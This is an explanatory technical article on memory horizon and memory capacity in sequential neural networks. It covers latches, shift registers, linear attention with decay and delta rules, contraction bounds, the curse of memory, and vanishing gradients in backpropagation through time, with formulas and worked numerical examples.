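# Memory horizon and memory capacity in sequential neural networks

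## What memory horizon and memory capacity mean

A sequential neural network reads its input one piece at a time and gives an output after each piece. Many language models, speech recognisers and forecasting systems work this way. A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at each step it outputs a list of probabilities for the next token. Good predictions often depend on something much earlier in the text, such as a name from the first paragraph. The network can use that name only if it has kept it in some form.

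A network's memory horizon is the furthest back, in steps, that an input can be and still measurably affect what the network does. Its memory capacity is how much information about past inputs an observer could recover from the network's state at one moment. Researchers measure capacity in inputs, pairs of items or bits, depending on the task.

Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, write a sequence model with a fixed-size memory as two functions:

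s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)

y_t = G(s_t, x_t)

Here x_t is the token at step t and y_t is the output. The state s_t is the set of numbers the network carries from one step to the next, and the state size is how many there are. If the network has several layers, s_t includes the states of all of them. A recurrent model is any sequence model whose state does not grow with the length of the input. Earlier tokens affect y_t only through s_{t-1}, so if two different histories leave the network in the same state, the same later tokens will produce the same outputs for both.

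F and G also contain parameters, which are easy to confuse with the state. During training, a program runs the network on examples, computes a loss L that measures how wrong the outputs were, and moves each parameter θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L, where η is the step size. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, while the state changes with every token. In *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do not count trained parameters as memory, because they encode regularities of the training data and not the particular sequence being processed. A model can rely on its parameters to complete "the capital of France is", but it needs its state to repeat a phone number from the top of a document.

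### A latch and a shift register

Two tiny machines show that horizon and capacity are separate quantities.

The first is a one-bit latch, also called a flip-flop. *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) defines it with two states, high and low, and three inputs: "set" makes the state high, "reset" makes it low, and "read" leaves it unchanged. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) turns the same machine into a small language of instructions, each followed by a bit. In the string "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0", the machine writes 0, ignores two bits, and reads back 0. The string "w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0" is illegal because the latest write stored a 1. The capacity is one bit, and the horizon has no limit because any number of ignore instructions can come between the write and the read without changing the answer.

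A shift register has N cells in a row. At each step, every cell's content moves one place along, the newest input enters the first cell, and the oldest drops off the end. White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, build it as a linear network that stores each of the last N inputs along its own direction of the state. Such a network recalls inputs perfectly up to a lookback of N and not at all beyond it, according to *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018).

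Here a latch and a three-cell register receive the same five inputs. The register stores every bit regardless of the instruction.

| Step | Input | Latch | Register (newest first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 1 | 1 | 1 – – |
| 2 | ignore 0 | 1 | 0 1 – |
| 3 | ignore 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 4 | ignore 1 | 1 | 1 0 0 |
| 5 | ignore 0 | 1 | 0 1 0 |

By step 4 the register has lost the first bit, but the latch still has it. The register holds the last three bits, which the latch never stored. A register with a thousand cells would have a thousand times the latch's capacity but still a shorter horizon.

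Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about larger systems, treating capacity and persistence as independent: a small memory can last as long as the system runs, and a store that grows with the data can discard its old entries quickly. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) states that a fixed state imposes a finite memory horizon, which is true of the models it studies, whose stored contents fade at every step. It is not true of fixed states in general, as the latch shows. A fixed state does always limit capacity, because a machine with M distinguishable states can distinguish at most M histories.

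*Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) describes a common measurement that relates the two quantities for states made of continuous numbers. Researchers feed the network random numbers and, for each delay τ, fit the best linear readout that reconstructs the input from τ steps ago. The score for that delay is 1 minus the readout's squared error relative to the average squared size of the input, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The capacity is the sum of the scores over all delays, and for a linear network with N state numbers it cannot exceed N. A shift register reaches this limit with N perfect scores followed by zeros, while another network might reach it by scoring 0.5 at each of 2N delays. On a graph of score against delay, the capacity is the area under the curve and the horizon is the delay at which the curve becomes too low to matter.

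### How the main families update their state

The classical recurrent network mixes each new input into its old state. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2018) write it as

h_t = tanh(U x_t + W h_{t-1} + b), y_t = softmax(V h_t)

where h_t is the state and U, W, V and b are parameters. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities. Every step rewrites the whole state, so new inputs gradually overwrite the traces of old ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the standard textbook, present this network together with the LSTM, a variant with gates that makes long gaps easier to learn.

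Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, keep the past differently. For each token a Transformer layer computes three vectors: a key k_t, a value v_t and a query q_t. It stores the key and the value, and compares the query with every key so far:

o_t = Σ_i w_i v_i, with w_i = exp(q_t·k_i) / Σ_j exp(q_t·k_j)

In softmax attention, the output o_t is a weighted average of the stored values, with the most weight on values whose keys best match the query. The stored keys and values form the key-value cache, which gains one pair per token and never overwrites any. Park and Yang point out that a Transformer fits the two-function form above only if its "state" includes this whole cache. Old tokens remain available without decay, but storage and computation per token both grow with the length of the text.

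Linear attention removes the exponential and the division. The sum then becomes Σ_i (q_t·k_i) v_i, and since the query no longer sits inside a nonlinear function, the network can add up the products of keys and values before the query arrives:

S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T, o_t = S_t^T q_t

*Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) introduced this form. Its full version also passes keys and queries through a function that keeps the similarities positive, and divides the result by a running total. The state is a single matrix of fixed size. In the language models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained for *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), the state has 131,072 numbers per layer. A cache that stored a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every token would exceed that size after 64 tokens.

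The saving reduces accuracy. If all the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one key returns exactly that key's value. But at most d keys of d numbers each can all be at right angles. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, conclude that beyond d pairs, the retrieved value must contain some of the other values. Also, because new pairs are simply added to the matrix, a key that arrives again with a new value returns the sum of the old and new values, not the new value alone.

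Decay deals with old content by shrinking all of it:

S_t = α_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T

The decay rate α_t lies between 0 and 1, and in many models it depends on the current input. Mamba-2 uses this rule. It belongs to the state-space models, a group of recurrent models with a linear state update. The delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues brought to linear attention, replaces one entry instead. It looks up the value currently stored under the incoming key, compares it with the new value, and adds only a fraction β_t of the difference:

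S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_{t-1} + β_t k_t v_t^T

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, argue that each rule covers a weakness of the other. With decay alone, removing one outdated pair means fading every pair. With the delta rule alone, a model changes one pair at a time and has no quick way to clear its memory when the subject changes. Their combined rule multiplies the old state by α_t before the delta update:

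S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_{t-1} + β_t k_t v_t^T

To see the differences, suppose the matrix returns 3 and 5 for the orthogonal keys a and b, and then key a arrives with the new value 7. The decay rate is 0.9 where there is one, and β is 1.

| Update rule | Query a returns | Query b returns |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 10 | 5 |
| Linear attention with decay | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| Delta rule | 7 | 5 |
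| Delta rule with decay | 7 | 4.5 |

Some large models use these rules. Qwen3.5 is a family of hybrid language models, which mix recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers. According to Mia and Amini (2026) in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, three in four of its layers use the combined rule.

### How fast a stored value fades

With a constant decay rate α, a stored contribution shrinks to α^n of its original size after n steps. It reaches one half when α^n = 1/2, so the half-life is n = ln 2 / (−ln α). At α = 0.99 this gives 0.6931 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. At α = 0.999 it gives about 693 steps, so a small change in α near 1 changes the half-life greatly.

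The definition of the horizon includes the word "measurably" because the contribution never disappears completely. *Naju* (2026) gives the example of a decay rate of 0.999, where 36.8% remains after 1,000 steps and 13.5% after 2,000. At a decay rate of 0.99, the horizon is 69 steps if the threshold is half the original strength, and about 458 if it is one percent. Two papers that use different thresholds can therefore report quite different horizons for the same network and both be correct.

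In trained models the rate usually changes from token to token, and the share that survives is the product of the rates over all the intervening tokens. Mia and Amini note that this product is only an upper bound in models that also use the delta rule, since the delta update can erase more.

*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports such products for the matrix memory in a trained language model. For six of its heads (parallel copies of the memory, each with its own decay), the product fell to 37% within one to three tokens, while for nine others this took between 5 and 322 tokens. The model also has a separate state vector, which it rewrites at every step. The part of this vector that carried content lasted for tens of tokens. Raw similarity between the vector at one moment and the same vector later would overstate the memory's length, because it levelled off near 0.65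 and stayed there out to 1,500 tokens due to a constant average component that is present whatever the text.

### What a state could hold and what a test finds

The update rule and the state size limit how much a network can hold. Training determines how much it actually holds, which can be far less. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave a language model with delta-rule layers a passage of text followed by the same passage again, and scored its prediction of each token in the repeat. With passages of 4,096 tokens, it predicted about half the tokens correctly, roughly as many as it did without having seen the passage. After further training on copying, it scored 99.8% at that length with the same state size, so the state had already been large enough. The extra training also reduced the model's accuracy on text it had not just seen from 49.4% to 22.4%.

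Park and Yang found something similar when they asked models about one person from a list of short fictional biographies. Fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on the task, raised the recall of a recurrent model called RWKV-7 from 13% to 84% on lists of 64 biographies. The same training left another recurrent model, Gated DeltaNet, at 12–17%. With one training run per model, it is hard to say whether Gated DeltaNet lacked memory capacity or the right training.

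In the flip-flop experiments, the Transformers that Liu and colleagues trained made occasional errors when reading back a single bit, whereas a one-layer LSTM made none in 100 training runs. A lack of memory capacity does not explain the Transformers' errors, because a two-layer Transformer can represent the latch exactly and its cache contains every bit it has read.

The wording of a question also affects how much of a network's memory a test detects. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in a set of trivia documents with random substitutes, so that a model could succeed only by using the document. Under the usual prompt, a softmax-attention model produced the substitute 16.4% of the time and a recurrent one 14.4%. When the prompt instead repeated the four words that came just before the answer in the document, the scores rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. Both models had kept far more information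 than they used under the first prompt, and the difference between them became clear only under the second. Success on a task like this shows that the network held at least that much information, but failure is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because the information may have been there and gone unused.

### Kinds of evidence

A proof about these limits covers every possible setting of the parameters, as long as its assumptions hold. For example, no amount of training can raise the linear capacity score above N. But a proof that a network can represent a solution does not guarantee that training will find it, as the flip-flop errors show.

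Controlled tasks use artificial sequences, often with random keys and values so that the network's parameters cannot contain the answers. An experimenter can lengthen the gap before recall or add pairs while changing nothing else. These tasks are therefore the cleanest way to measure how much a state holds. However, the networks are often small and train on little besides the task, so a good score may be better evidence of what an architecture can learn than of what a language model will do.

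Measurements on language models have the opposite problem. The text is realistic, but much of it can be predicted without any memory of the passage. The 50% score in the copying test was therefore weak evidence of memory until Lindqvist and Orvieto compared it with the score without the passage. Average prediction error is also a poor measure of memory. In their sample of web text, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare two-token sequence that had appeared earlier in the same context, so a model could fail on all of them with little effect on its average error.

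## Theory: why stable recurrent networks forget

If every update of a recurrent network brings its possible states closer together, the trace of an old input shrinks exponentially, whatever the network has learned. This result has a short proof, and most of the theory of memory horizons either derives its consequences or looks for ways to avoid such rapid forgetting.

### The contraction bound

Run two copies of the same network on inputs that differ at a single step. Count the newest input as number 1, and let the copies differ at input number j. Suppose the update F is a contraction, meaning that for any states s and s′ and any input x,

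‖F(s, x) − F(s′, x)‖ ≤ ρ‖s − s′‖, with ρ < 1

If the two inputs differ by Δ, the states differ by at most KΔ just after that step, where K is the update's greatest sensitivity to its input. Both copies then receive the same j − 1 later inputs, and each update multiplies the gap by ρ or less. If M is the output's greatest sensitivity to the state, the final outputs differ by at most

M K ρ^(j−1) Δ

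This holds for every j above 1. (The newest input can also reach the output directly, without passing through the state.)

At ρ = 0.9, the factor ρ^(j−1) is about 0.00003 for input number 100. At ρ = 0.99, it is still 0.37 for that input but falls to 0.00004 by input number 1,000. A more sensitive output hardly helps, because M only multiplies a bound that shrinks exponentially with distance. At ρ = 0.9, making M ten times larger extends the horizon by 22 steps.

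The classical tanh network is a contraction whenever its matrix W shrinks every vector, since tanh never enlarges a difference. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, use "stable" for networks that contract in this sense, and prove that a network with a finite window can replace any of them. Their replacement is the same network restarted from a state of zero k steps ago, so that it sees only the last k inputs. If B is the largest size of an input, the full network's state at the restart has size at most KB/(1 − ρ). After k contractions the two states differ by at most ρ^k times that amount. To bring the difference below ε it is enough that

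k ≥ ln(KB / ((1 − ρ)ε)) / ln(1/ρ)

With KB = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 66 steps at ρ = 0.9 and 917 at ρ = 0.99. Gradient descent with a step size that shrinks as 1/t also trains the replacement and the original network to nearly the same predictions, provided the window grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

Miller and Hardt then forced trained networks to be stable and checked whether they lost accuracy. The plain tanh network lost little or nothing on four tasks. On a word-prediction task, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) fell from 146.7 to 143.5. The LSTM did about as well as before on music and on labelling travel queries, but its perplexity on the word task rose from 95.7 to 113.2. Miller and Hardt attribute much of this gap to their conditions for the LSTM, which are stricter than necessary. The unconstrained LSTM contracted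 over blocks of about 100 steps when they measured it only on real text and on states they could find by gradient search. They conjecture that finite-window networks can always approximate the recurrent networks people train in practice. The evidence for that is thin, since average prediction error is a poor measure of memory.

### Networks with several stable states

Contraction is an assumption, and quite small networks violate it. Here is a latch made from one tanh unit:

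s_t = tanh(2s_{t−1} + x_t)

Without input, this unit has two stable states, near 0.96 and −0.96. An input of 3 switches it from low to high and an input of −3 switches it back, while inputs between −0.53 and 0.53 never switch it. Two copies that start in opposite stable states stay about 1.9 apart under identical small inputs, so no ρ below 1 can satisfy the contraction condition for all pairs of states. Near either stable state, small differences are multiplied by about 0.17 at each step, so small disturbances fade quickly.

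The contraction bound also fails to apply to some matrix memories, for a different reason. Linear attention without decay never shrinks the difference between two states, and the delta rule shrinks it only along the incoming key. These models lose old content through interference and overwriting, which the bound does not cover. If the whole state is multiplied by a decay rate below some fixed ceiling less than 1, the bound applies again, with ρ equal to that ceiling. But if decay rates can be extremely close to 1, the bound may be too loose to matter.

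### The curse of memory

A contracting network has particular trouble when the influence of past inputs on the right answer falls as a power of their distance. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* cites several measurements of natural language in which correlations fall off roughly this way. If influence falls as 1/j, an input 1,000 steps back has a tenth of the influence of one 100 steps back. With ρ = 0.99, the contraction bound falls by a factor of about 8,500 over the same range. Any decaying exponential eventually drops below any power law, so for a fixed ρ there is always a distance beyond which the network must underweight the past.

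Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what this costs a linear network in continuous time. The target output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the network has to reproduce the curve of weights using exponentials. With enough units it can approximate any integrable curve as closely as desired. If the curve and its derivatives decay exponentially, the error falls as a power of the number of units m. The difficulty is with curves that have a power-law tail, t^−(1+ω). Li and colleagues cut such a curve off at time T and fitted the rest, which gives an error of at most a constant times

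T^−ω + (ω/m) T^(1−ω)

For a total error of ε, the first term requires T of about ε^(−1/ω), and the second then requires about ωε^(−1/ω) units. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes 10 units at ω = 1, 50 at ω = 0.5 and 2,500 at ω = 0.25. The phrase "curse of memory" first described this rapid growth. But the unit count is an upper bound that comes from one way of building the approximation, and Li and colleagues left open whether a network needs that many units.

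Their second result is a lower bound on training time. They added to the target a dependence on inputs centred at distance D in the past, and started the network from a point where it already fitted the short-range part. The time before training made noticeable progress grew at least as fast as e^(cD)/D², for some positive constant c. In the gradient, an error at distance t is multiplied by e^(−wt), where w is the speed at which a unit forgets, so even a large error far back produces almost no correction. The same kind of factor weakens error signals as they are passed backwards during training. The proof assumes white-noise inputs and a diagonal recurrent matrix, though Li and colleagues saw similar plateaus when they trained nonlinear networks.

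Adding a nonlinearity does not remove the problem. *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Li, 2023) proves that if tanh networks can stably approximate a target, the target's memory must decay exponentially. To measure memory, the paper switches on a constant input at time 0 and measures how fast the output is still changing at time t, relative to the size of the input. An approximation is stable if its error goes to zero as the networks grow and depends continuously on perturbations of the parameters up to some fixed size β₀. The proof also requires that the parameters stay bounded and that the memories of the perturbed networks all fade at a common pace.

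In continuous time, a stored value changes as e^(λt), so a slowly fading memory needs λ just below zero, such as −0.001. A perturbation of 0.01 could raise λ to +0.009, and the stored value would then grow by a factor of about 8,000 over 1,000 time units. Larger networks can fit more of a power-law tail only by moving λ closer to zero, so the perturbation they can tolerate shrinks towards zero.

One way to avoid this problem is to train a parameter w and set λ = −e^w, which is negative for every w. The same perturbation of 0.01, applied to w, changes λ from −0.001 to about −0.00101. *StableSSM* (Wang and Li, 2023) showed that state-space models suffer the same curse when λ is trained directly, and that this kind of reparameterization lifts it. The paper concludes that S4's better long-range memory comes from how it parameterizes λ, and that its linear update alone would not have been enough.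 The theorem for lifting the curse is narrower than the one establishing it, because its main version covers linear targets and perturbs only the recurrent parameters. The memory of any single trained network still fades exponentially, but reparameterization lets λ move safely closer to the stability boundary as networks grow.

None of these theorems includes a latch as a target, because they all require a pulse's effect on the present to go to zero as the pulse recedes into the past, and a latch that stored the pulse violates this. They also measure influence, which is weaker than recall. Wang and Li point out that a small value of their memory measure means the model has forgotten an input, but a large value does not mean it remembers the input clearly.

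### Covering a long past with few decay rates

A network with many decay rates can do far better than its average rate would suggest. *HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem as one of compression. It represents the inputs so far as a curve and stores the N coefficients of the polynomial that fits it best, updating them at each step. The best fit depends on how much weight each part of the past gets. Under an exponential weighting with N = 1, the method reduces to the gated update, which keeps a fraction of the old state and adds a fraction of the new input. With a sliding window of fixed length, the update has to subtract the input that is leaving the window. The network no longer has that input, so the method estimates it from the stored coefficients, which adds a second source of error.

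The most interesting choice weights the whole history equally. The update is then

c_{k+1} = (1 − A/k) c_k + (1/k) B x_k

where c_k holds the coefficients and A and B are fixed. With N = 1, both A and B equal 1, and the state is just the running average of the inputs. An input's share of a running average falls as 1/k, which is a power law. This is possible because the factor 1 − 1/k creeps towards 1, so no single ρ below 1 covers all steps. The price is detail, since the same N coefficients must describe an ever longer curve. The method has no built-in timescale, so if the same signal arrives twice as fast the coefficients pass through the same values in half the time. On a test where a network reads the pixels of a handwritten digit in scrambled order and then names the digit, Gu and colleagues reached 98.3%, more than a point above the previous best recurrent network.

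Later state-space models simplified this design to a set of independent channels, each with its own constant decay rate, which raises the question of how to space the rates. It helps to describe a channel by its time constant, the number of steps in which a stored value falls to 37% of its size. Time constants of 1, 4, 16 and 64 correspond to decay rates of 0.368, 0.779, 0.939 and 0.984. Choosing the weights so that the sum equals 1/j exactly at those four distances gives

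1.700e^(−j) + 0.347e^(−j/4) + 0.070e^(−j/16) + 0.039e^(−j/64)

| Steps back | Target 1/j | Four exponentials | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5000 | 0.5402 | +8% |
| 8 | 0.1250 | 0.1244 | −0.4% |
| 32 | 0.0313 | 0.0332 | +6% |
| 64 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.0078 | 0.0053 | −32% |
| 256 | 0.0039 | 0.0007 | −82% |

Four channels reproduce the power law to within about 8% from 1 step to 64. Beyond that, the sum falls well below the power law because even the slowest channel has decayed. A fifth channel with a time constant of 256 would extend the range by another factor of four, so the number of channels needs to grow only with the logarithm of the distance.

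A constant ratio between successive time constants matters because evenly spaced forgetting rates (the reciprocals of the time constants) leave a large gap. Four channels with rates evenly spaced between 1/64 and 1 have time constants of 64, 2.9, 1.5 and 1, with none between 3 and 64. Adding channels wastes most of them, because more than half of 64 channels evenly spaced over the same range have time constants of two steps or less.

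*Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* compares three ways of spacing N channels to approximate a power law j^−β, with β between 0 and 1, over distances from 1 to T. The error is the largest gap between the approximation and the power law in that range. The constant c differs from row to row.

| Spacing | Bound on the error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | at least about e^(−cN/log N) | some channels nearly coincide, leaving gaps elsewhere |
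| Linear | at least about e^(−cN/√T) | most channels are fast |
| Geometric | at most about e^(−cN/log T) | the range is fixed in advance |

The case against linear spacing is strong for long inputs, because √T grows much faster than log T. The case against random spacing is weaker than it looks. That bound matters when N grows while T stays fixed, but in a model with 64 channels and a context of thousands of tokens, log N is smaller than log T. The paper's notation is also confusing, because it uses the same formula for both the linear and the geometric grid. Its theorem on geometric spacing makes sense only as a claim about constant ratios. Song's construction, described below, independently supports the recipe.

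A fixed geometric grid wastes channels early in a text. If it covers distances up to 65,536, only half of its channels have time constants short enough to be useful at token 256. The proposed remedy slows every channel except the fastest as the text grows, by dividing the logarithm of the channel's decay rate by a power of the current position. The slowest channel then fades as a power of position, much like a running average. In language models of 180 and 440 million parameters, the full method improved average scores on standard language tasks. It also clearly improved long-range retrieval in Mamba-2, but the gains in other architectures were more mixed.

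### The price of an accurate forecast

Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, determines how many state numbers a power law requires for one forecasting task. The network predicts the next value of a random sequence, and the best possible forecast is a weighted sum of past values with weights c·j^−p, where p > 1. The error τ is the mean squared error beyond that of the best forecast. For a linear state of r numbers, the smallest achievable τ lies between two curves of the form e^(−C√r) with different constants C, so an error of τ requires on the order of log²(1/τ) state numbers. Reducing τ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the logarithm and so roughly quadruples the state.

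A power law is a continuous blend of exponentials (for instance, 1/j is the integral of e^(−jt) over all positive t), and a geometric grid samples that blend. A smaller error requires both a wider range of time constants and closer spacing within the range. Each requirement grows in proportion to log(1/τ), and the number of channels is their product, so it grows as the square of log(1/τ).

For the lower bound, Song arranges the weights b₁, b₂, b₃, … in a matrix whose entry in row i and column k is b_{i+k−1}. A linear state of r numbers can produce only matrices of rank at most r. The power law's matrix has non-negligible components beyond any rank r, so every network of that size leaves some error. The result assumes that no frequency dominates the sequence or is missing from it. The bound also extends to updates that are linear in the state but have gates that depend on the current input,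 if the inputs are independent Gaussian noise and some technical conditions hold. Input-dependent decay of this kind therefore does not improve on the log² growth for that task.

Song also asks how much history a forecaster needs, using a standard model of fractional long memory. Its strength d lies between 0 and 1/2, and the weights in its best forecast fall as j^−(1+d). If V_L is the forecast error using the last L observations and V_∞ the error using the entire past, then to leading order

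V_L − V_∞ = V_∞ d²/L

The limit applies to any predictor that sees only L observations, including a Transformer. The decline is slower than L^−(1+2d), the rate suggested by adding up the squares of the missing weights, because distant observations in this process are correlated with each other, so the errors from leaving them out accumulate.

Even so, at d = 0.4 the excess error is only 0.16% with a window of 100 observations and 0.016% with a window of 1,000. A forecast from a short window can therefore be almost as accurate as the best forecast, even when the sequence has "long memory" in the statistical sense. This is why forecasting theorems are a poor guide to recall. The four channels in the example above hold four running sums, which may be enough for a good forecast, but they are not enough to recover 64 arbitrary inputs.

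For nonlinear networks, Song returns to the contraction bound. The target again weights independent Gaussian inputs by c·j^−p, and the network contracts by ρ at each step, with K and M held fixed. Write δ = −ln ρ for its distance from the edge of stability. Past a distance of roughly (1/δ)·ln(1/δ), the contraction bound lies below the weights the target requires, and the network must miss the rest of the tail. To reach an error of τ it therefore needs

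δ ≤ C τ^(1/(2p−1)) log(e/τ)

At p = 1.5 the exponent is 1/2. Ignoring the logarithm, reducing the error a hundredfold therefore requires δ to be ten times smaller, which makes the slowest possible time constant ten times longer. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a network close to the edge of stability can still have the wrong weights.

In Song's experiments, a state-space model with fixed ρ left 1.1% of the variance of a power-law target unexplained at its largest width. It left 0.0007% on an exponential target that faded exactly as fast as ρ allowed, and 4.5% on a slower exponential, where adding width made no difference. The slower exponential serves as a control because it is a simpler curve than the power law, yet the model did worse on it because the target faded more slowly than the model's contraction allowed. When Song moved ρ towards 1, the state-space model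 kept improving, while a gated nonlinear network stopped improving partway.

### How predictable inputs reduce learned memory

A network that could remember may still learn not to. Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, solved the training of a linear network exactly for inputs that resemble their predecessors. The network reads T inputs and gives one output at the end. With a single hidden unit, the input i steps before the last one reaches the output with weight c·bⁱ·a, so the decay rate b controls all of its memory. Training lowers an error that includes the cost term

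½ c²a² Σ_{i,k} b^(T−i) C_ik b^(T−k)

where C_ik is the correlation between inputs i and k. When inputs are positively correlated and b is positive, every off-diagonal term adds to this cost.

In their main example, the target's correlation with each input is multiplied by 0.6 for each step into the past. With uncorrelated inputs, b settles at 0.6, exactly what the task requires. When neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.3, b settles at 0.41. At a correlation of 0.6, the network first builds some memory and then loses it all, ending at b = 0. At 0.9, b ends at −0.5, and the unit responds to changes in the input instead of its level.

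A network that starts from small weights develops positive memory only if the target's correlation with the previous input, divided by its correlation with the current input, exceeds the correlation between the two inputs. Below this threshold, the current input carries more information about the previous one than the task requires. The threshold doesn't depend on sequence length or on correlations over longer gaps. Fokam and colleagues report that it also predicted where memory appeared in nineteen real series, including weather, finance and brain recordings. The exact solution rests on restrictive assumptions, including that the task splits into independent directions and that the initial weights line up with them.

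The effect also depends heavily on the network having only one unit per direction. When Fokam and colleagues added a second unit and started from small random weights, one unit settled at b = 0.6 and the other at b = 0 in all 100 runs, with correlations between 0.7 and 0.9. The second unit passes the current input straight to the output, for which Mamba and S4 use a separate connection. With that path available, predictable inputs change only the output weight on the memory, not how long the memory lasts. In the ideal solution for this example, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the weight on the remembered past to 45% of its value for uncorrelated inputs. The weight reaches zero at a correlation of 0.6 and is negative above that.

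## Theory: why training signals fade over long sequences

A network carries an old input forward only if training has given it parameters that do so. Training relies on error signals that travel backwards through the same steps, and these signals can shrink exponentially, just as the trace of an input does. One effect can also occur without the other. For example, a latch can hold a bit forever and still receive almost no training signal across ten steps.

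### Backpropagation through time

To lower the loss, a training program needs its gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter. Backpropagation through time treats a run of T steps as a network of T layers that all share the same parameters θ. Let L_t be the loss at step t, and let J_t = ∂s_t/∂s_{t−1} be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each state number with respect to each number in the previous state. The program then does the following:

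1. It runs the network forwards and stores every state.
2. At the last step it computes the error signal e_T = ∂L_T/∂s_T.
3. It moves back one step at a time, using e_{t−1} = J_tᵀ e_t + ∂L_{t−1}/∂s_{t−1}.
4. At each step it multiplies e_t by the direct effect of θ on s_t, holding s_{t−1} fixed, and adds up the results.

In a network whose state is a single number, s_t = w s_{t−1} + x_t, with w = 0.5 and s_0 = 0, the inputs 1, 0, 0 give the states 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the final state should have been 1 and the loss is ½(s_3 − 1)², the error signal at step 3 is −0.75. Each step back multiplies the signal by w, so it is −0.375 at step 2. The direct effect of w on each state is the previous state, so the gradient with respect to w is (−0.75)(0.5) + (−0.375)(1) = −0.75. Because the gradient is negative, gradient descent increases w, and the network forgets more slowly.

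Over k steps, the factors multiply. An error at step t reaches step t − k as

(J_t J_{t−1} ⋯ J_{t−k+1})ᵀ ∂L_t/∂s_t

If every Jacobian multiplies the signal by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it (0.9^100) remains after 100 steps. If each multiplies it by 1.1, the signal grows by a factor of about 13,800. These are the vanishing and exploding gradient problems. The total gradient is seldom zero even when the signal from distant steps vanishes, because the parameters are shared and every step contributes to the total. But the contributions from recent steps are much larger than those from distant ones, and a higher learning rate scales both equally, so it doesn't correct the imbalance.

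In the classical tanh network, J_t = diag(1 − h_t²) W. If W shrinks every vector, the network is a contraction, and the training signal vanishes. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) gives a more general condition. If γ is the steepest slope of the activation function, gradients vanish when the largest eigenvalue of W is below 1/γ in absolute value, and they can explode only when it is above 1/γ. This threshold is 1 for tanh and 4 for the logistic sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4. The proof bounds the norm of W, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. Because the norm can be much larger than the largest eigenvalue, it is safer to apply the condition to the norm in nonlinear networks.

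Sepp Hochreiter analysed this product in a German diploma thesis in 1991. Small initial weights make the product tiny, so learning is extremely slow, while large ones make it unstable. To address this, Hochreiter considered either shortening the sequence by removing inputs that a second network could predict, or designing a network in which all parameters affect the gradient by similar amounts.

### The latching dilemma

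Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, connected the vanishing gradient to the need for reliable storage. They wanted a network to store information for any length of time, resist noise in its inputs, and be trainable in reasonable time. They argued that when a network can do the first two, gradient descent has trouble training it in reasonable time.

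A network that stores a bit must keep its state within one of two regions. Where the update enlarges small differences between states, noise grows and may push the state into the wrong region. Robust storage therefore requires the state to stay where the update shrinks differences. The derivative of the present state with respect to an earlier one is the product of the Jacobians of the updates between them. Since each of these Jacobians is also a shrinking factor, the derivative goes to zero exponentially as the number of steps grows.

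The tanh latch s_t = tanh(2s_{t−1} + x_t) from the previous section is an example, since its slope near either stable state is only 0.17. After ten steps there, an error signal shrinks to less than 0.00000002 of its original size, although the latch still holds its bit. Near 0 the slope is 2, so the signal would grow about a thousandfold if the state stayed there for ten steps, but even slight noise can determine which stable state it moves to.

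A perfect memory can still have a vanishing gradient, because a derivative measures the effect of a very small change. Writing the opposite bit at step 1 would reverse the latch's output at step 1,000, but gradient descent uses only the effect of small changes, and changing the written value by 0.001 would barely affect that output.

Bengio and colleagues tested this on nearly the simplest task possible. A single tanh unit received a few inputs that determined the sequence's class, then random noise, and had to output 0.8 or −0.8 at the end to indicate the class. They let training adjust the informative inputs directly, which is easier than training another network to produce them. In 20-step sequences with three informative inputs, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the initial recurrent weight was small. Training also failed more often on longer sequences.

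Suppose that, in a larger network, subnetwork A detects an event and subnetwork B has to remember it. Before B has learned to store anything, A's output has little influence on the final error, so A receives almost no training signal. Once B latches reliably, the signal vanishes on its way back through B. There may be a short period in between when A can learn, but it may not be long enough.

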